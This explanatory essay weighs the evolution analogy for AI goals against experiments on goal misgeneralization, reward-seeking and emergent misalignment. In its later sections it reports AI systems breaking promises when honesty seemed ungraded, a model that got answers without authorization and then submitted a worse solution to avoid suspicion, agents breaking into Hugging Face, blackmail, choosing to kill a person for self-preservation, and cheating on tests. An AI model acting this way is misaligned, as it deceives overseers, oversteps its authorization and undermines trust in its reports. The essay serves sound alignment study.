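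### Selection among AI systems

Two papers from 2026 model a future in which AI systems undergo selection. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) imagines AI systems that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each system's successors receive, and that amount is the system's fitness. Biological mutations are small and random, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with it.

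In this model, a system's long-run success depends on how good it is at designing successors and on how good those successors are at designing their own. Suppose system A receives enough computing power for ten successors, each of which receives enough for one. System B receives enough for five, each of which receives enough for six. A has more descendants in the first generation, but if later generations continue at the same rates, B will have 180 in the third generation and A will have 10.

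Harris proves that fitness need not rise, since each system might design a worse one. Fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of successors just like itself. But high fitness is good for people only if it reflects what they want. If deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours both ability and deception.

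Some invented figures show how fast this could happen. Suppose an honest system earns 8 units of computing power for its ability, while an equally able but deceptive one earns 10. The ratio of deceptive to honest systems then grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, deceptive systems would become the majority in 21 generations.

Eicher (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. In the simulation, each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief is scored on how well it does on an alignment test and how much good it does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does well on the test but causes harm. Models that do better on the test leave more copies. When the two scores were unrelated, a quarter of beliefs were expected to be deceptive at the start, and 34.7 per cent were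 deceptive at the end. When the two scores matched perfectly, no beliefs were deceptive.

In another version, Eicher drew 10 per cent of beliefs from a deceptive group, and 31.8 per cent were deceptive at the end. These figures are not directly comparable, because the final one counts every belief that tests well and does harm, including some from the groups that Eicher labelled benign or neutral. The real increase was therefore probably less than threefold. In the most complex version, deception fell significantly without loss of test performance only when the evaluators improved, the tests changed over time and the models could mutate.

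Neither paper shows how often deception would help an AI system. Both assume that some harmful traits raise a system's score, so selection unsurprisingly favours them. The models are more useful for comparing remedies. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the benefit of charming an evaluator, but an objective measure can still favour harmful traits, just as selecting hens by egg count favoured the aggressive birds.

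These papers also do not depend on gradient descent resembling natural selection, because they describe literal selection, in which whole AI systems leave more or fewer successors. Neither model includes a step that computes how to adjust a network's weights. Selection and gradient descent could operate together if, for example, a company trained ten models by gradient descent, kept the one that did best on its tests and built the next generation from it. Selection would then act between generations, even if gradient descent worked exactly as intended within each.

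### A missing comparison

None of these experiments trained matched agents by evolution and by gradient descent on the same objective, then compared their goals under new conditions. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, did part of this. They used gradient-based reinforcement learning to train agents on a reward that counts the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple simulated worlds, these agents survived and spread their genes better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. But this result doesn't show what goals the agents had, because an agent can spread its genes very well while pursuing only food and safety, as people once did.

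Qiu and colleagues' experiment with concise answers came closer to comparing goals. But it started from language models already trained with gradient descent, so it could not show what evolution would produce from scratch.

A full test would need four groups of agents, two trained by evolution and two by gradient descent. In one group of each pair, the outer process would adjust only an inherited reward, as in Ackley and Littman's world, and leave the agents to learn everything else. In the other, it would adjust the weights that produce the agents' behaviour. Researchers would continue training until all four groups scored equally well, then change the world so that the objective and its proxies favoured different actions.

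If Pope is right, the agents' goals should depend mainly on whether the outer process shaped their reward or shaped their behaviour directly. If evolution and gradient descent produced different goals even when both adjusted the same thing, the update rule would matter too. If all four groups pursued the same proxies, the differences between the two processes would be a weak reason to expect gradient descent to do better, at least in small networks.

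## Evidence from trained AI models

Simulated birds and foragers only stand in for the systems the argument is about. Researchers can also test trained networks directly by creating situations where the intended goal and its proxies require different actions.

### What a trained model could pursue

Suppose a company trains a model to write software and wants it to care about producing software that works. A program called a grader scores the model's code, and training rewards the model whenever the code passes a set of tests. The model could learn to pursue working software, a passing score from the grader, or something that usually accompanied a passing score, such as finishing every task or agreeing with the user.

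Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mixture of such correlates, too complicated to predict. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect training to produce roughly the behaviour it was designed to produce. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies "reward-seekers", models that pursue the grader's approval. A reward-seeker may pursue approval for its own sake, or it may have another goal and pursue approval to avoid being modified.

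The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished outcomes like these in a 2023 report on AI scheming, and they have human analogues. If selection for fitness continued for thousands of generations among people who understood it, some might come to want descendants for their own sake. Others might still want only sex and the company of children, but so strongly that they had very large families. A third group might care most about a religion and have many children to keep it from dying out. Birth records would not show which group someone belonged to. The human case has no equivalent of the company's wishes, because nobody intended human evolution to produce a particular result.

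### CoinRun

The best-known early experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on randomly generated levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

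In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

CoinRun is a real version of the imaginary maze with red doors. The reward was correct and the agent's skills carried over, but the goal did not. This shows, without any appeal to biology, that gradient descent can produce a mismatch. It is weaker evidence that mismatches are usual, because Langosco and colleagues deliberately left the goal ambiguous. When they put the coin in a random place in even a few per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Developers can fix an ambiguity this way if they anticipate it. An agent can also run to the right out of habit, without any plan, so the result may not apply to systems that reason about their goals.

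### How unrewarded traits spread

The Price equation, which Frank used to compare learning algorithms, can also track traits in a language model. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, write it for reinforcement learning as

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The variable s is how strongly an answer shows some trait, and T is the average of s over all the answers the model might give. The ratio ω is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The last term covers cases where the same answer gets a different trait score after the update, so it is zero if the answer alone determines the score. Such a trait becomes more common if the answers that show it become more probable, even if the trait did not contribute to the reward.

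Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small model and multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that another person had suggested a particular answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model follows the hint in 40 of 100 answers and otherwise guesses among the other three options. If hints are right 75 per cent of the time, 30 of those 40 answers are correct, but only 5 of the other 60 are. An update that makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely, relative to the wrong ones, raises hint-following from 40 to 43 per cent. If hints are right only 25 per cent of the time, both kinds of answer are correct equally often, and the update does not change hint-following.

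The results fit this reasoning. The researchers trained models for 100 updates with hints of different accuracy, then tested them with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Models whose training hints had been right 10 or 25 per cent of the time ignored the wrong hints, as did models trained without hints. The equation's estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change on average.

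The model learned to follow hints that were right half the time, which was easier than doing the sums but got only half the available reward. Doing the sums would have got all of it. But the model had only half a billion parameters, and one that was better at arithmetic might have relied less on hints.

Soubki and colleagues compare this with Belyaev's foxes, whose floppy ears they attribute to selection for tameness. Lord and colleagues' work casts doubt on that example, but the experiment does not depend on it. The equation only accounts for changes between two known versions of a model and does not predict a whole training run.

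In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for predicting which traits training favours. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If training reinforces 10,000 successful answers from 10 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can be reinforced about 1,000 times. With 1,000 kinds of task, that number falls to about 10. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced all 10,000 times in either case.

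An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Hubinger and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2019 to explain why varied tasks favour systems that work out solutions for themselves.

### Models that follow their grader

A model whose goal is to please its grader usually behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its developers. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, to change what models believed the grader and some other authority preferred. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader liked double quotation marks in code and users liked single ones, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy then used double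 quotation marks much more than the second, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

Researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This trend was strong in some evaluations and mixed in others. The models' preferences among those other authorities changed comparatively little.

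The same method worked for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task (per cent) | Grader rewards honesty (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended largely on believing that honesty was being graded.

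These were intermediate versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released, and the effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. However, the o3 versions and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, probably including how much reinforcement learning they had. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found only small, gradual changes inside the models it examined, mostly in features related to formatting. Adjusting those features directly reproduced about 80 per cent of the improvement. In such models, reinforcement learning may mostly bring out what they learned in pretraining.

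A reward-seeking model has adopted something very close to its training objective, whereas humans did not adopt genetic fitness as their goal. The main problem with such a model is that its training objective is not what the developers want. This difference from humans fits the critics' argument about missing concepts, because models can learn about graders from their training text.

Reward-seeking may also be harder to remove than the mistake in CoinRun, where moving the coin in some training levels penalized the agent for running to the right. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well on new training examples too, so Højmark and colleagues expect that adding them may not help.

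### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not disclose. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave almost none. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humans. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class, the effect largely disappeared.

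The flawed code was much the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the code implied about the assistant. A common explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and training it on secretly harmful code makes it act more like a character who would write such code. Natural selection has no close equivalent, because a genome does not encode the personalities of many other individuals.

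Training can use the same effect for good purposes. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, wrote realistic conversations to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. In one, a user asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good answer retracts the claim. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with such conversations and compared the model with one trained on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation.

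The new model did better on 44 of 53 alignment and safety evaluations that the researchers had not built the training data around. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Another model, whose 5 per cent contained only health conversations, improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. After further training on bad medical advice, the model trained on all the traits kept more of its good behaviour than the comparison model did.

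This is the best evidence here for the critics' view that developers can get roughly what they train for. The health experiment is especially useful because the model could not have just memorized the right answers for other fields. But it does not rule out reward-seeking. A model that learned that graders like conscientious answers would probably also improve on many tests, and might stop being conscientious when its input suggested that nobody was grading it.

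Different kinds of good behaviour also seem to be only weakly related. Across OpenAI's models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 between scores on different alignment evaluations, so a developer who fixes one fault can't assume that the others are gone.

### Faults that are hard to see

Soubki and colleagues suggest correcting unwanted traits by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer shows one. The penalty works only as well as the method for detecting the trait, and a model's answers do not always reveal how it arrived at them.

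Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. In the first, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In the second, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

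Developers can evidently correct a fault more easily once they know about it, at least in the situations they test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did.

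### Whether the drives are alien

Yudkowsky and Soares interpret bad behaviour by AI models as a sign of "alien drives", which lead to helpfulness most of the time but not always. In the online material for their book, they list six kinds of case, which Barnett and colleagues quote:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left itself messages.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
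- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots contributed to users' delusions, psychosis and suicides.

Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all human behaviours, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler himself was human. They add that such behaviour is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not antisemitic. They think these examples support a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives.

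Nothing on the list requires an alien motive, but models learn to imitate people in pretraining, so we would expect their misconduct to look human whatever its cause. Cheating on a test could come from imitating dishonest programmers or from a strong attachment to passing tests. These explanations predict different behaviour once the model has other ways to get a high score, but the behaviour on the list is consistent with both.

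*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to have more or less of each of 24 traits, then measured how the other traits changed. They also scored predictions of the results, on a scale where 0 meant no useful information and about 0.85 was the highest possible score. A theory based on human psychology scored 0.30, which was among the best. The highest score was 0.36, but only if the scoring ignored predictions that the entrant had left blank. Human psychology therefore helps somewhat to predict how a model's traits are connected, but most of the pattern remains unexplained.

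Whether bad behaviour is "rare" also depends on the setting. It can fairly be called rare in ordinary conversations, but it is more common on difficult tasks with automatic scoring, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 48 per cent suggests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AIs "routinely take unintended actions to score well", for example by writing code that works only for the test cases. It also describes this misbehaviour as somewhat incoherent, which counts against a single hidden goal. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood Research, describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that could make a model try to do well in training.

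Human-like drives would not necessarily be safe either. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a person who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster, because people want different things and are often selfish. Barnett and colleagues were responding to the narrower claim that training produces motives unlike any human's.

### Whether experiments make the comparison unnecessary

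Some critics think everyone should now stop using evolution as evidence about AI. They compare it to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all past wars. That average is a reasonable guide if one knows nothing else, but good information about the armies involved should outweigh it. Broad analogies may have been the best evidence about AI twenty years ago, but researchers can now train a network, change its situation and see what it does. The critics think even poor evidence from such experiments is better than evidence from human history.

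Yudkowsky and Soares answer that language models are a noisy source of evidence. Developers repeatedly train the models to act friendly, so friendly behaviour reveals little about what the models want. Barnett and colleagues object that one could raise the same doubt about anyone who acts friendly. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't believe that without specific evidence. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no observation could refute.

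The cookie example is weaker than it looks, because we trust the colleague partly from knowing a lot about people, including what they do when nobody is watching. We know much less about AI models, and researchers run tests like the one on o3 to learn more. That test provided specific evidence that some models' good behaviour depended on being graded. It also showed that claims about hidden motives can be falsifiable.

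Other readers of the essay defended reasoning without experiments. Some dangerous strategies, such as behaving well to avoid further training, may work only for systems more capable than today's, in which case their absence now would be weak evidence about later models. More capable models may also be better at recognizing tests. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between users and a grader as a test, then siding with the users. The researchers changed models' beliefs through fine-tuning partly to avoid this problem, since models could easily have recognized a preference stated in the prompt as a trap.

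This limits what experiments can show, and the evolutionary comparison does not remove the limit. Early humans were not AI models and could not study the process that was selecting them. Experiments can at least show how behaviour changes as training continues, as with the four versions of o3.

CoinRun is already enough to support the modest claim that a system trained on X need not want X, without the comparison with natural selection. The comparison may even be misleading about which goals to expect. It suggests that trained systems will want correlates of their training objective, as people want sugar and sex. The CoinRun agent and the models that followed hints fit that pattern, but the late version of o3 seems to have moved towards the training signal itself.

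## How far one historical case can support a prediction

Someone can accept every difference that critics point to between natural selection and gradient descent and still think that human evolution is some evidence about AI. Natural selection produced a general intelligence that does not aim at genetic fitness. Several defences of the analogy start from this fact, so they don't depend on who is right about any single difference.

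### The car maker run by space clowns

Pope holds that if we understand why human abilities rose so suddenly, and those causes are absent from AI development, we shouldn't cite human evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. In his parable, engineers are trying to build reliable cars, but their prototypes can't yet carry as much as one strong person. Someone warns that more powerful cars will tend to explode. None of the prototypes has ever exploded, but cars from an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., did. The engineers find that EVO-Inc. is run by insane space clowns who fit their cars with live landmines instead of hubcaps. Other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from this except to avoid landmines, because there is no general "explodeyness" that affects all carmakers.

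Pope adds that the wrong comparison can do harm. An ordinary car's fuel tank can ignite in a crash. Engineers who studied EVO-Inc.'s crashes might decide that flying shrapnel was the main danger and put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not reduce the risk of fire.

Zvi Mowshowitz drew a different lesson from the same story. If a leading car company really had fitted landmines, he argued, we would have learned something about how well companies notice obvious dangers. Pope answered that this assumes the landmines had some cause that also affects other manufacturers. He is right about the story, because he wrote it so that the cause is known and applies only to the clowns. In real history, the cause may be unknown or may apply more widely, and *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes that we know it in the human case.

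Mowshowitz also objected that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since the causes of any two events differ somewhere. Pope replied that most facts are indeed not evidence about each other. For example, he can't learn about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme from the pattern of dust on his pillow. He accepts that evolution and AI training share some causes, but says that those causes play different roles. In both, a stronger optimizer that runs for longer makes more progress. Combined with culture, this implies a sudden leap in human history, but in AI it implies only that progress will continue as it has.

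### Whether the opposite outcome would have been reassuring

Mowshowitz's main argument is that if civilization had developed through millions of years of steady progress, and people consciously tried to spread their genes, almost everyone would have found this somewhat reassuring about AI. He concludes that what actually happened must make us more worried.

Your present estimate of a probability must equal the average of the estimates you would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if one outcome would lower your estimate, the other must raise it, but not necessarily by as much. Suppose there is an even chance that optimized learners have a general tendency to end up with unintended goals. Suppose also that people were certain not to pursue fitness if the tendency exists, and 99 per cent likely not to if it doesn't. Finding that people do pursue fitness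 would then have cut the probability of the tendency from 50 per cent to zero, while finding that they don't raises it only to 50.25 per cent. The rise is small because people were unlikely to pursue fitness whether or not the tendency exists.

Similarly, Pope calls the imagined history nearly impossible and says it would contradict almost all his ideas about how optimizers gain abilities, so he can't say what he would have concluded about AI. Mowshowitz finds it easy to picture. He suggests that a culture might honour those who have the most descendants, and that this might be why its technology develops so slowly. Another reader objected that a world isn't plausible just because someone could write a novel about it.

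Mowshowitz conceded that if the human outcome was close to inevitable, there is no reason to cite it as evidence, and people should discuss whatever made it inevitable. He still thinks the outcome was much less certain than Pope does.

### The number in dispute

Bayes's rule shows how much depends on this. Let H be the hypothesis that optimizing a learner for one thing generally gives it other goals, and let E be the fact that people do not pursue genetic fitness. Then

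P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)]

If we start from even odds on a general tendency (H) and assume that it would make the human outcome (E) certain, then P(H | E) is 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* is P(E | not H), the chance that people would have turned out this way even without a general tendency.

Even without a general tendency, something specific to evolution, such as the small genome or the lack of any concept of fitness, might have guaranteed the outcome. If the probability of this is *s*, and the outcome otherwise had a 10 per cent chance, then *q* = *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*).

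| Chance that causes specific to evolution guaranteed the outcome, if there is no general tendency (*s*) | Chance of the outcome without a general tendency (*q*) | Resulting probability of a general tendency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Two thirds | 70 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Certain | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |

Pope is at the bottom of the table. He wrote out this calculation for the sudden rise in human abilities, with *q* close to 1. He also calls the gap between human values and fitness "easily predicted" from evolution's two-level structure. Mowshowitz gives no figure, but his argument works only if *q* is well below 1.

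The result also depends on the starting probability. If *q* is 10 per cent, someone who starts at 10 per cent ends up at 53 per cent, and someone who starts at 90 per cent ends up at 99 per cent. The human case is therefore unlikely to lead people who disagreed strongly at the start to agree.

As the table shows, a general tendency and a cause specific to evolution both predict that selection for fitness would produce people who don't want fitness. However surprising that outcome is, we can't use our surprise to determine which of them is responsible. To separate them, we need evidence about other processes, such as breeding and AI training.

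Estimates of *q* are also vulnerable to hindsight, because an outcome tends to look inevitable once we know it. One check is to ask whether anybody could have predicted it. Zack Davis considers this in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a fictional dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia thinks that aliens watching early humans could have foreseen that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun instead of gene frequencies. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could, but says they could also foresee that a language model will care about three things for which humans have no words. Being able to predict the human outcome therefore doesn't settle the matter, since the aliens might be relying on a general law that also applies to AI.

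The calculation also assumes a particular description of what happened. Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts the same history as a success for evolution, and the history should make anyone who accepts that description less worried.

### The only known case

Doomimir keeps returning to human evolution because it is "our only example of an outer optimization loop producing an inner general intelligence". Yudkowsky gave the same reason in *AGI Ruin*. If so, human evolution is the best evidence of its kind, but it is still a sample of one.

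The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the probability of an event from past cases, starting with no idea how often it occurs. If every frequency is equally likely at the start, and the event has happened in all *n* cases so far, the probability that it happens next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One case gives two thirds, and ten would give 11/12. The billions of people alive today count as one case because they share one evolutionary history. The figure of two thirds also assumes that AI training belongs in the same class as human evolution, which critics deny. The less alike the two are, the closer the probability should stay to one half.

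Human evolution may not be the only case. A reader of Davis's dialogue pointed out that every baby's brain is a neural network that starts close to random and learns to be generally intelligent. Barnett and colleagues give an example of how predictable this learning can be. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably come to condemn it too. Human brains provide billions of cases, but they all begin with similar innate drives, which an AI system would lack.

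AI is also becoming a second case. Some defenders used to add that gradient descent had not produced anything like a human-level mind. That claim is harder to maintain now that public models can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

A more modest defence of the analogy is that no better comparison exists. *The evolution argument sucks* criticises the analogy but admits that no alternative seems to make the same point more defensibly. This may be a good reason to use human evolution when explaining the idea to a newcomer, but it isn't a reason to be more confident that the idea is true.

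### The argument without evolution

Other defenders say the analogy was only ever a teaching aid. On this view, thinking about evolution helps people notice certain features of AI training, and they can then drop the analogy and think about the training directly.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, points to an example from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up caring about red barns, or it might instead like moving its arm smoothly, receiving approving looks or seeing bright colours. Most likely it has a mixture of such preferences, all of which lead it to paint the barn. Harms notes that evolution is not part of this argument.

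As in the red-door maze, many different networks could have reached the same low training loss. This is a matter of logic, so no disanalogy with evolution can refute it.

It also leaves open which of those networks training will find. Davis's dialogue gives an example from modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. An enormous number of programs give correct answers for all inputs up to 10¹⁰⁰ and wrong answers after that, yet even Doomimir guesses that the shortest program that is correct up to 10¹⁰⁰ will stay correct beyond it.

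The number of alternatives can be misleading, as a simple model shows. Suppose a search finds a program of *b* bits with probability proportional to 2⁻ᵇ, so each extra bit halves its chances. If the intended program takes 20 bits and 1,000 unintended ones take 40 bits each, the search is about 1,000 times as likely to find the intended one as all the others combined. If the intended program takes 40 bits and a single unintended one takes 20, the search is about a million times as likely to find the unintended one. For the barn painter, the outcome depends on whether "paint the barn red" is simpler for a network to acquire than "get approving looks", and nobody knows how to calculate that.

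Harms was replying to the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who had listed five differences between evolution and reinforcement learning. The blogger puts the chance of an AI catastrophe from misalignment at 2.6 per cent. Harms concedes the most on two of the differences, that developers deliberately train systems to behave well in new situations and that people, unlike evolution, can carry out a long-term plan.

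He doubts that this foresight will be enough. He imagines a human mind copied onto a computer, which then edits itself until all it wants is to earn money as an accountant. Practically none of a language model's training deals with how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared humans for condoms. This worry is reasonable for technologies nobody has invented, but people also face situations they never trained for and often cope by applying values they already have.

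The blogger also asked which AI behaviours correspond to the human liking for sex. Harms answers with a list of habits that go along with good behaviour in training, including politeness, refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, ending a reply with a question and assuming that the current year is the year of training. The list shows that training gives models many habits, but not that a model wants any of these things for their own sake. A model that stops asking questions as soon as a user objects probably doesn't want to ask them for their own sake.

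Harms gives a stronger answer to the fourth difference. The blogger argued that evolution selected for fitness and never for organisms that explicitly cared about fitness. Harms replies that reinforcement learning is the same, because the reward depends on what a system does and not on what it believes. The last difference is that AI systems supposedly stick closer to their objective in training than animals do in the wild. Harms objects that animals live in a far messier environment.

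Harms concludes that the analogy is closer than the blogger thinks, but that having a designer who can check, anticipate and adapt is an important difference. His pessimism therefore depends partly on how well developers will do those things, and human evolution is no evidence of that.

### Whether the differences are beside the point

Doomimir makes the most sweeping defence. He grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but doesn't think the differences "are relevant to the morals I draw". His moral is that evolution disproves what he calls the naïve mirroring expectation, the belief that training a system on a reward produces a system that pursues that reward.

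The historical case disproves the rule that training for X always produces X, because one counterexample refutes a universal rule, however little it resembles the case we care about. But Simplicia never believed the rule and calls it "a really dumb idea". She thinks that whether developers who train for X get X depends on what X is and how they train. A refuted rule may still hold in most of the cases that matter, so the differences between natural selection and gradient descent are still relevant to how often it fails.

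In Simplicia's own explanation of the human case, selection's only guidance was which gene variants spread, so accidents of the ancestral environment determined which drives people acquired. Developers, by contrast, can supply billions of examples of exactly the output they want, which rules out far more alternatives. She guesses that the simplest function that predicts internet text is just a predictor, not a schemer that steers conversations towards easily predicted words.

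Doomimir objects that developers then immediately apply reinforcement learning. Simplicia isn't very worried by this, because most of a model's ability comes from imitating people in pretraining. Developers also often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and this penalty becomes very large for answers the pretrained model would almost never give. This reply was better in 2024 than it is today, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning.

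By the end, Doomimir and Simplicia have moved from evolution to how precisely developers must specify an AI's goals. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires specifying them to within 100 bits, or one possibility in about 10³⁰. He compares present methods to recovering Shakespeare's lost works by training a simple text generator on the surviving ones. Simplicia asks how much it matters if the reconstruction is only approximately right. We can't answer her question from human history, because it doesn't show how far an AI's values could differ from ours before the result became terrible.

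Readers of the dialogue criticized both characters. One thought Simplicia should have pressed Doomimir on whether recent models fit the theory of optimization behind his pessimism. The same reader thought Doomimir should have raised situational awareness, a system's knowledge that it is being trained or tested, which could make good behaviour in training misleading.

### What else the analogy predicts

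Critics object that nobody uses evolution to predict how networks train, except in arguments about disaster. The comparison does not explain, for example, why the optimizer Adam performs differently from its close variant AdamW. If the comparison doesn't help with anything researchers can check, these critics see little reason to trust it about superintelligence.

Defenders have answered with a list of parallels. The table gives four of them, with the most likely reason for each match.

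| In living things | In neural networks | Why they match |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation is slow with too few mutations and breaks down with too many | Training works best with a moderate step size | True of almost any search that makes small changes |
| Species lose traits that their surroundings no longer require | A network trained on a second task often loses the first | In both, nothing protects an old solution that has stopped being useful |
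| Antibiotic-resistant bacteria often do worse where there are no antibiotics | Networks trained to withstand attacks often do worse on ordinary inputs | Protection has a cost, though the mechanisms differ |
| Long periods of stability end in rapid change | Some networks suddenly learn a general rule long after memorizing their examples | Probably coincidence: critics attribute the first to changing surroundings, while the network's data stay the same |

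The parallels are mostly real, but they carry little weight under Bayes's rule. The first two would be just as likely if natural selection and gradient descent had only local search in common, and few people dispute that they share that much. Defenders also found these parallels after the facts about networks were known.

An exchange about step sizes shows how easily people can find parallels between evolution and training. A critic observed that developers usually reduce the step size as training goes on, and knew of nothing similar in evolution. A defender replied that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates per unit of DNA, so a network that grows more complex during training should also take smaller steps. But if developers had instead increased the step size, someone could probably have found a biological parallel for that too.

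Comparing natural selection with gradient descent is likely to mislead about which solutions are feasible. A mutation can act through millions of successive steps as a body grows, and selection doesn't penalize this as long as the steps use little energy. A network has to produce each piece of text in a few hundred steps. A solution that is simple for evolution may therefore be out of reach for a network, and vice versa.

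Critics add that comparisons with the brain have been much more productive than comparisons with evolution. The visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and the hippocampus is often cited as an inspiration for letting systems learn again from stored experiences. A defender of the evolution comparison objected that counting designs is unfair, because researchers publish new designs but rarely publish general truths about optimization. That may explain why there is little evidence that the evolution comparison is productive, but it doesn't show that it is.

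The theory of selection has supported better predictions than the history of human evolution. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment with hints, the Price equation closely estimated how an unrewarded trait would spread. The estimate relied on measuring how the trait correlated with reward in that particular model, and facts about human evolution, such as our liking for sugar, would not have helped.

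Barnett and colleagues charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable, which is overstated for the modest version of the argument. The red-door maze anticipated the CoinRun result by three years, and the CoinRun agent could have turned back for its coin, which would have counted against the argument. The charge is more justified for the claim that a catastrophic mismatch is nearly certain. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict how easily AI with today's command of language could be made to behave in a friendly way, and then held that their theory had been compatible with this all along.
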